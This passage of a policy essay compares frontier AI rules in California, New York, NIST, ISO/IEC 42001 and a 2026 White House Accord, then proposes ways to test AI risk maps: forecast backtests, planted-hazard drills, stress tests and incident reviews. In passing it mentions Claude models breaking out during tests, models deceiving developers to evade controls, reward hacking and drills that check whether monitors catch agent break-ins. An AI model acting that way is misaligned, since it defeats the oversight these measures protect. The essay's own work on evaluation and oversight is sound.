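*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) calls the 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's law. All of these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so none would have helped with Anthropic's break-in of January 2026, which the company found seven months later. A duty to search test transcripts every month might have helped, although Anthropic's first search missed the break-in.

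Definitions also limit what regulators learn. In California, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Claude break-ins injured nobody and happened during tests, so they would probably not have qualified. California's regulators may therefore never hear of the near misses that would be their most useful warnings.

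California will begin publishing yearly anonymized incident reports by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. These should help researchers count incidents, but a yearly report is slow compared with the four to six months of warning before the autumn 2026 attacks. By the same date, the state's technology department must start reviewing the definition of a frontier model every year. This gives lawmakers a regular chance to correct the 10²⁶ threshold as training methods improve.

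### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The AI Risk Management Framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) breaks them down into 72 items.

Under Map, an organization describes what its system is for, who will use it, which parts come from other suppliers and whom it could affect. It then estimates how likely and how large each effect is, using sources such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from people outside the development team. The results should be enough to support an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Because incident reports are an input, an organization that follows Map properly will have to revise these estimates as new cases appear.

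NIST's Measure function states most clearly that organizations should test their measurement methods. They should regularly assess whether their metrics are appropriate and their testing processes effective, and collect feedback on how well measurement is working. People who did not build the system should take part. But NIST leaves the choice of test to the organization and sets no interval, minimum result or penalty.

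ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organization's whole system for managing AI. It follows the plan-do-check-act cycle used in quality control. The organization assesses its risks, puts controls in place, audits itself, has senior managers review the results, corrects what went wrong and checks that the corrections worked. It repeats risk assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes.

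The standard also requires a risk assessment process that can give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. In principle this tests the method, but a certifier mostly sees whether the organization has a process and follows it. If two teams used the same flawed biology test and got the same reassuring score, their results would be consistent and comparable but not valid, and an auditor without expertise in biology could easily miss the flaw.

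### The White House Accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. Companies set up internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and alignment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator does the same, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The Accord creates no legal requirement, though President Trump called it morally binding.

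It originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists several that the White House announced on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

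The Accord also does not specify who may audit or what independence means. Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argues that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the largest risks out of scope. Schellman sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord's text does leave both points undefined.

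Whether the Accord requires companies to test their methods depends on how auditors read it. The controls include monitoring a model's abilities. An auditor could check that the monitoring works by planting a known problem to see if it is found, or could confirm only that the monitoring software is switched on.

| Regime | Reassess the model | Revise the framework | Test the method |
|---|---|---|---|
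| EU code | Yes | Yes | Partly, through its rules on valid evaluations |
| SB 53 | At release, and for internal use | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act | At release | Yes | No, unless the state adds a rule |
| NIST | Yes, voluntary | Yes, voluntary | Yes, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if certified | Yes, if certified | Partly, if certified |
| White House Accord | Through continuous monitoring | Not stated | Possibly, voluntary |

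Company policies add little here. The yearly outside review in the Anthropic policy that SaferAI read covered only procedure.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders now check methods anyway, under private agreements. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can require some redactions, but METR may disclose them, as it did in its autumn assessment. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

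Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The two may have similar access, but bank examiners have more authority because they work for a government agency that can order a bank to change. METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a defined scope. Transluce has six weeks to study how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). This is the clearest current example of outsiders testing a developer's method. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine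 their own alignment or that of their successors. The team will also examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under. Without that explanation, readers could take a finding that the assessors saw no problem to mean that there was none.

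Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September, and critics think the pilots fall well short of it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not yet met the promise.

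Restrictions on whom reviewers can talk to matter most when they are testing a method, because the person who knows that a test is weak may be a junior engineer whom nobody thought to put on the interview list.

### Fixed intervals or triggers

Yearly reviews can look infrequent given the pace of AI progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold between yearly reviews, about threefold in six months and 1.8-fold in three.

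This favors triggers, which start a review when a specified event occurs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related case against relying on one test just before release. The intrusion at Hugging Face came from OpenAI models at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Triggers tied to training stages or to a model's first internal use could start a review in time.

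Event-triggered reviews depend on someone noticing the trigger and admitting that it has occurred. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not identify an earlier acceleration in its research until afterward. Phrases such as "reasonable grounds to believe" also leave the decision to the company that would have to pay for the review. Scheduled reviews leave much less room for argument, and they catch slow changes that never amount to an event.

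The EU code uses both fixed review dates and triggers, and applies whichever comes first. If risks change at random times, a yearly review alone leaves each change unexamined for six months on average. If triggers catch 80 percent of changes immediately and the yearly review catches the rest, the average delay falls to 1.2 months. The remaining 20 percent may include the worst cases, since a company is most likely to overlook a change that its tests can't detect. A fixed date therefore makes most sense for testing the method itself, because a flaw in the method doesn't set off a trigger.

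### Binding rules or guidance that can change quickly

Supporters of binding rules can point out that four leading developers weakened or dropped their voluntary promises to pause. Competition gives each company a reason to do less than it would if its rivals had to do the same. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft, which is itself a developer and did not sign the Accord, is asking for a rule that could bind both it and its competitors.

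The case for guidance rather than law is that nobody yet knows which tests the law should require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Laws are also slow to take effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, almost 19 months before its effective date. A law that had named particular biology tests in 2025 might now require companies to run tests that most new models pass.

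Guidance can be slow to change. NIST's framework was still at version 1.0 in November 2026, nearly four years after its release. Binding rules need not be detailed. The Carnegie report supports California's approach, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify it. This works only if those bodies have the staff and access to do so, and the report urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

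Penalties are modest so far. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. The duty to publish may have more effect than the fine, because investors, customers and journalists can react to a bad report within days.

A law could require every large developer to test its risk assessment method once a year, have an outsider with no stake in the result confirm which tests it ran, and publish how often the method failed. The developer would choose the tests and could replace them as better ones appeared. No current law in Europe, California or New York requires this much.

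## Methods for testing and revising a risk map

Even if a law required developers to test their risk assessment methods, they would still have to work out how. Other industries test theirs by comparing forecasts with results, staging drills, reviewing accidents and having separate teams analyze the same hazard. Each method can find mistakes that the others miss, but all of them need some adjustment for AI.

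### The traffic-light test for banks

Every day, a bank with a large trading business estimates a loss that it should exceed on only 1 percent of days. If its estimates are accurate, it should exceed them two or three times over 250 trading days, or about a year. In 1996 the Basel Committee introduced a test in which supervisors count these breaches and put the bank in one of three zones.

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
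|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 3% |

A bank in the yellow zone may have a faulty model or may just have been unlucky, so supervisors ask what caused the breaches before deciding how to respond. In the red zone, they presume the model is faulty. Under the original rules, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its estimated loss, and a red result raised the multiple to four.

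The test has a mixed record. Many banks had few breaches in the calm markets before 2007, but some had far more than ten a year during the financial crisis. Their earlier green results had shown only that their estimates suited calm conditions. The test also ignores the size of a breach, so a loss of ten times the estimate counts the same as one just above it.

### Twenty forecasts about AI

AI developers don't get a new result every trading day, so in a year they can test 90 percent ranges but not 99 percent estimates. A developer could write down 20 forecasts in January, each with a range that should contain the result nine times out of ten. The forecasts might cover scores on hacking tests, the cost of a practice attack, and how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

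If the ranges are right, the developer should expect two misses. Six or more would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. The zones below follow the same idea as the Basel test.

| True miss rate | Green (0 to 3 misses) | Yellow (4 or 5) | Red (6 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as claimed | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| 20% | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| 30% | 11% | 31% | 58% |

A red result is strong evidence that the ranges are too narrow. A developer that misses twice as often as it claims would still get a green result 41 percent of the time, so a green result is weak evidence that the ranges are right.

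These percentages assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently, but forecasts about AI often don't. If one new training method raises every test score, six misses may all come from a single mistake. The developer should look at what the misses have in common, including their direction. If all six results were above the forecast range, the developer has probably underestimated the pace of progress.

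A developer could also avoid misses by making its ranges uselessly wide. Statisticians prevent this with an interval score, in which lower is better. For 90 percent ranges, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Suppose one forecaster predicts a test score of 40 to 60 and another predicts 20 to 80. If the result is 55, they score 20 and 60, so the narrower forecast has the better score. If the result is 65, the first forecaster scores 20 + 20 × 5, or 120, and the second still scores 60.

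### Outcomes analysis and its current status

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, detect fraud and set prices. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, three American regulators describe outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If the errors are large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The regulators add that this analysis helps to evaluate expert judgment in models that rely heavily on it. Most AI risk models are of this kind.

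The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. An AI company could have a review team with the expertise and independence and still ignore it.

The regulators issued this guidance on April 17, 2026, to replace a 2011 version. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

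In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for those systems. The framework advises that uses with worse potential consequences may need more independent validation, and the OCC expects to update it regularly (OCC, 2026). But it does not set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). AI developers can therefore borrow a well-developed method from banking, but there is no binding American banking rule for applying it to generative AI.

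*Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (Alaghmandan and Streltchenko, 2024), written by two Canadian supervisory officials, describes a firmer practice. Validators set minimum performance requirements before a bank starts using a model. If the model later falls short, the bank must stop using it and review it. An AI developer could apply the same rule to a capability test. If the test failed to detect a known skill, the developer could no longer use a low score to justify a release.

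Banks hold capital that can absorb losses their models failed to predict, but AI developers have no such buffer. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm from AI agents. Their proof assumes that review can't intercept the harmful action in time, and they have not yet calibrated their model to real data. Still, if the first breach might be a catastrophe, a developer needs tests it can run before anything goes wrong, in addition to backtests.

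### Drills with a planted hazard

In a blind drill, someone plants a known hazard and checks whether the people or software responsible for finding it succeed. Airports have used such drills for decades. In 2015, news outlets reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Passenger complaints or a count of confiscated items would not have shown this failure rate, because nobody knows how many real weapons get through.

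An AI developer could run a drill as follows:

1. A small group outside the monitoring team chooses a path from the risk map, such as an agent that leaves its test environment.
2. The group creates harmless records of such an attempt and mixes them with ordinary ones.
3. The group records whether the monitor raises an alert, how long that takes, and whether the alert reaches someone with the authority to act.
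4. If the company responds, the group measures how long the safeguards take to put in place.

The last step is to test the response time on which the safety buffer depends. The earlier example assumed that safeguards take two months and set the alert threshold at 10 hours. If a drill shows that they take four months, the threshold should be about 7 hours.

Developers can also test whether auditors would find a dangerous tendency in a model. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but couldn't see its weights or training data, failed. This gives some indication of how much auditors' success depends on their access, though four teams are too few to establish a reliable success rate.

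A drill also needs enough planted hazards. A monitor must catch 59 out of 59 before the developer can be 95 percent confident that it catches more than 95 percent of similar hazards. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of hazard that someone thought to plant. Adding real incidents, such as the 2026 break-ins by Claude models, helps because they include mistakes that the planners overlooked.

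### Stress tests and the price of a hypothetical disaster

A stress test estimates the losses that an imagined event would cause. In 2009, American regulators asked the 19 largest bank holding companies how they would cope with a deeper recession, and concluded that ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. But a stress test can mislead if the scenario omits the real danger. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October.

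Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wants the U.S. government to run a similar exercise for AI. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) bases its proposal on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created the program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks between insurers and the government. Since 2016, the Treasury Department has also collected data from insurers in an annual "data call."

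The Treasury writes a detailed scenario, and insurers estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the exact location of the crash and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims, and divide the losses between themselves and the government. A contractor combines the answers before sending them to the Treasury, so no company has to show the government its own exposure. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

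All but the smallest insurers have had to participate since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. More than 700 insurers may have taken part that year, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's of London. The program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

For AI, the Treasury might describe criminals using a stolen model to disable software that hundreds of hospitals rely on. Insurers' answers would help estimate the size of the harm, which is often the least developed part of an AI risk model. The exercise could also test the risk map if developers had to say which indicator would have changed first, what its trigger was and how long they would have taken to respond.

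Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might spread across countries and set off others, which would make it much harder to price than a single attack. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, points out that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, so existing insurance data may not help much. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover.

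The terrorism program is also a poor fit for many digital risks. In a submission to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, argues that the program was not designed for cyber risk (FDD, 2026). Terrorist attacks probably account for only a fraction of the losses that companies want cyber insurance to cover. An AI program would also have to include crimes and accidents.

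Carpenter and his co-authors hope that the discipline of underwriting will reduce exaggerated fears. It may do so for estimates of damage, but a data call does not measure how likely an event is, because insurers are told to assume the event and estimate its cost. The Treasury compares their answers with similar estimates from the states, which can show that the two sets of figures agree but not that either is accurate. It has also used a new scenario every year since at least 2020. An AI version should repeat one scenario each year, so that a change in the estimated loss can be evidence of a change in the risk rather than a result of choosing a different disaster.

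### Incident reviews

To test a risk map after an incident, reviewers have to check whether the map contained the path the incident took, in addition to asking the usual questions about what caused the incident and how to prevent another. They need a copy of the map dated before the incident, because it is easy to read a vague phrase such as "misuse of tools" as a prediction afterward. They should reconstruct the path step by step and look for each step in the old map.

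| What the reviewers find | What to revise |
|---|---|
| The path was on the map, with a reasonable probability | Nothing in the map, though the safeguards may need work |
| The path was on the map but seemed far less likely | The estimate, and others that rest on the same assumption |
| The map relied on a safeguard that failed | The evidence required for that safeguard, and every path that relies on it |
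| The path was missing | The map, and the search method that overlooked it |

In the last case, the reviewers should add the missing path and look for similar omissions. For example, if the map left out a contractor's test environment, they should look for other outside systems that the company's staff forgot.

A series of reviews can measure how complete the map is. If the map contained the paths of 9 of the 12 incidents in a year, its coverage was 75 percent. With so few cases, the true figure for such incidents could be from about 43 to 95 percent. Coverage could also be lower for catastrophes, because the incidents that companies find tend to be common and visible.

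Reviews help only if companies investigate small events and act on what they learn. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the vent system involved in the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion had released flammable vapor eight times between 1994 and 2004. BP and the previous owner therefore had repeated chances to notice the path that led to the explosion.

AI companies may hesitate to share such evidence because it could expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity. Jackson and colleagues write that experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modeling suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith. The experts also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gathers reports through a third party because airlines were reluctant to give data directly to their regulator. Allen likewise proposes an AI incident database modeled on aviation's.

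*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests an insurer owned by the AI companies it covers. Because members would help pay for one another's losses, they would have a financial reason to find one another's mistakes, and the insurer would enforce standards and organize peer reviews of incidents. But members might also agree to keep embarrassing findings private, so a regulator should be able to read the reviews.

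### Independent teams mapping the same risk

If only one team makes a risk map, nobody can tell how much of it reflects the danger and how much reflects the team's habits. A regulator can find out by having several teams map the same evidence independently and then comparing their maps.

In chemical engineering, the European Union's ASSURANCE project, which reported its results in 2002, had seven teams analyze the same ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed greatly, but they largely agreed on which accidents were most serious. Someone could therefore have used the results with some confidence to decide which pipe to protect first, but the teams might have disagreed about whether the plant met a numerical risk limit.

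Teams mapping the same AI risk should compare the paths they found, how they ranked them, and the probabilities they assigned. Suppose one team finds 20 paths and another finds 16, with 12 on both lists, for a total of 24 different paths. By the method used earlier to estimate the gaps in incident databases, the full number would be 20 × 16 / 12, or about 27, so both teams would have missed about 3. The real number is probably higher, because teams that read the same research tend to overlook the same paths.

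When estimates differ, the teams should exchange assumptions one at a time. If one team expects 5 attacks a year and the other expects 50, the first can rerun its model with 50. If the results then nearly match, the teams disagree mainly about the number of attacks. If not, they also disagree about something else, such as how well a safeguard works. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about keeping several risk models, since a difference between them can reveal which structural assumption matters most.

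AI could make this replication much cheaper. Some researchers already use language models to imitate panels of experts, and the models' estimates have sometimes correlated closely with people's. But ten simulated experts based on the same model may all make the same mistake, and a model that can recognize a risk assessment might bias its answers. Language models are therefore useful alongside a human team, but they are a poor substitute for a second human team.

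Workshop participants thought that an organization that provides services to a developer should not later audit the result, because it would not be independent enough. Some wanted developers to produce the first version of each risk model and outsiders to challenge it with their own information. The outsiders would need to see the model's detailed assumptions, but the public might see only a summary if the details could help an attacker.

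### What developers can check without outcomes

The workshop's participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of AI risk modeling, partly because companies have documented few of the near misses that might stand in for catastrophes. Participants did not agree on a standard of proof but identified several partial checks.

One method is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary each input to see how much the result changes. Suppose a risk model assumes 10 attacks a year, a 2 percent success rate and $50 million in damage per success. The expected damage is then $10 million a year.

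| Input | Plausible range | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 5 to 20 | $5 million to $20 million |
| Success rate | 0.2% to 20% | $1 million to $100 million |
| Damage per success | $25 million to $100 million | $5 million to $20 million |

The developer should fund research on the success rate next, because even a perfect count of attacks would leave most of the uncertainty.

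Participants also suggested checking whether each input's importance stays stable when different experts supply the numbers. Analysts can measure importance with Shapley values, which attribute a share of a model's result to each input. If one panel's answers make the success rate most important and another's make it least important, the developer doesn't yet know which safeguard to improve. If the order of importance is stable, the model is coherent, though it may still be wrong.

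A third check is to test part of the model against an experiment. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing a trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. Once the result is part of the model, the model can't fail a test against it. For example, a risk model built on the forecasts for the Active Site trial would have overestimated the laboratory step about fivefold. After recording the error, the analyst could correct that estimate and check whether the same experts had supplied others.

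Workshop participants considered tracking assumptions more practical than validating a whole risk model. For every input, the developer records the underlying assumption, the evidence and its level of confidence, then watches for news that would show the assumption is false. For example, a developer might assume that few criminals can turn a capable AI model into a working attack system. The release of the attack program Artex in July 2026 should have prompted a review of that assumption within days. Threat reports, incident databases and records of how people use an AI model can all provide such news, provided that someone has access to them and the authority to reopen the risk model.

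### A register of four indicators

A developer can combine these checks in a register that it fills in before the year begins. Each indicator should have an owner and a different person who checks the result, a separation that Alaghmandan and Streltchenko consider essential in banks. The register below uses a fictional developer and illustrative figures.

| Indicator | Forecast for December (90% range) | Trigger | Result | Rule written in January | Decision |
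|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking tasks the best model completes half the time | 10 to 24 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours | Recalculate the trigger if the result is outside the range | Keep, with a trigger of 18 hours |
| Score on a biology troubleshooting test | 88% to 98% | 80% | 97% | Retire if the test can't distinguish the last three models | Retire |
| Share of planted break-ins the monitor catches | 90% to 98% | Below 90% | 78% (39 of 50) | Keep if the drill is realistic, and repair the monitor if it fails | Keep |
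| Accounts flagged for attempted attacks, per million | 20 to 40 | 50 | 26 | Change if monitoring misses more than half of confirmed cases | Change |

The first indicator started the year at 6 hours, and the developer considers 40 hours dangerous. The developer tests models every three months and needs another three months to put safeguards in place. The top of its forecast range was fourfold growth in a year, or twofold in six months, so it set the trigger at 20 hours, half the dangerous level. Actual growth was fivefold, or about 2.2-fold in six months, which gives a new trigger of 18 hours. A test in October showed 21 hours, which was above the old trigger. At that pace, safeguards would be ready in January, before models reached 40 hours in early March, but the warning could have come too late if the test had fallen on a different date.

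The biology score was within its forecast range, but the last three models all scored between 96 and 97 percent, so the test can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous. The developer retires it and runs a harder test on the same three models to get a baseline for later scores. It keeps the safeguards that the old test triggered, because a saturated test is no evidence that the danger has fallen.

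The monitoring result means the safeguard failed, not the indicator. If the monitor caught 90 percent of break-ins, it would do this badly only about 1 percent of the time. The developer keeps the drill and restricts the affected agents until the monitor passes.

The last indicator had the best-looking result, within its range and well below the trigger, but monitoring had flagged only one of the four confirmed cases of misuse that police and victims reported during the year. Four cases are a small sample, but the developer had chosen its rule in January, so it changes the indicator to include signs of resold accounts. For one year, it reports both the old count and the new one.

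Two of the four results were outside their 90 percent ranges. That would happen about 5 percent of the time even if the ranges were right, so the developer should continue the count next year. If it forecast each indicator every quarter, it would have 16 results a year instead of four.

### Few outcomes

Critics can object that 20 forecasts are too few to judge a method and that none of them will be about the catastrophe itself. Developers can partly solve the first problem by pooling results. If five companies each made 20 comparable forecasts, they should expect 10 misses in total, and 18 or more would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. If their true miss rate were 20 percent, a test that flags 18 or more misses would detect the problem 73 percent of the time, while one company testing alone would detect it 20 percent of the time.

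Pooling doesn't solve the second problem. Good forecasts of test scores show that a developer understands how fast models improve, but the developer may still be wrong about how improvement leads to harm. Trials, drills and incident reviews can test more of the steps between improvement and harm. The final step to a catastrophe will remain a judgment, and the developer should label it as one in the register.

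### Alarms that prevent the event

When an alarm leads to safeguards and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the alarm was right. Scoring every such case as a false alarm would push the developer to keep raising its alarm thresholds until something went wrong.

The developer should forecast something that its response to an alarm won't change. After an alarm about hacking ability, for example, it might predict that the model will pass a harder hacking test within three months when tested with its safeguards switched off. The result can confirm or contradict the alarm even if nobody ever misuses the model. For less serious risks, the developer can also introduce a safeguard for different groups of users at different times and compare the groups, but it would be reckless to do this with a safeguard against biological weapons. If no fair comparison is possible, the developer should record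 the alarm in a separate "unresolved" column and not count it for or against the method.

### Thresholds moved after the fact

A developer that can choose its trigger after seeing the results can make almost any indicator look good. If ten useless triggers each have an independent 10 percent chance of appearing to predict an event, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will.

Thresholds have to change when the evidence does, so a ban on changing them would do more harm than good. A better rule is to apply a new threshold only to later results. The developer publishes the old value, the new one and the reason for the change, then scores both thresholds for a year. If it can't publish the values for security reasons, it can leave a dated copy with an outside evaluator. A developer under commercial pressure could still choose a lenient threshold in advance, but its later results would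 show how often that threshold gave too little warning.

### Cost

Some of these tests are expensive, especially large trials with people, and workshop participants worried that risk modeling and AI evaluation already lack the resources to keep up. Others take little time or money. Writing down 20 forecasts might take a few days, and an incident review can use evidence that investigators have already collected.

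American bank regulators advise banks to match the rigor of their checks to how important a model is and how much depends on it. An AI developer could do the same by keeping a register for every major risk, reviewing every serious incident, and reserving large trials and independent teams for paths that could lead to mass deaths or the theft of its best models. Even at the high end of the terrorism program's yearly cost, $7 million, the expense would be 1.4 percent of revenue for the smallest developer subject to California's most extensive requirements. For the largest companies, money is likely to be less scarce than experts who understand both the danger and the models and don't already work for the company they would be checking.
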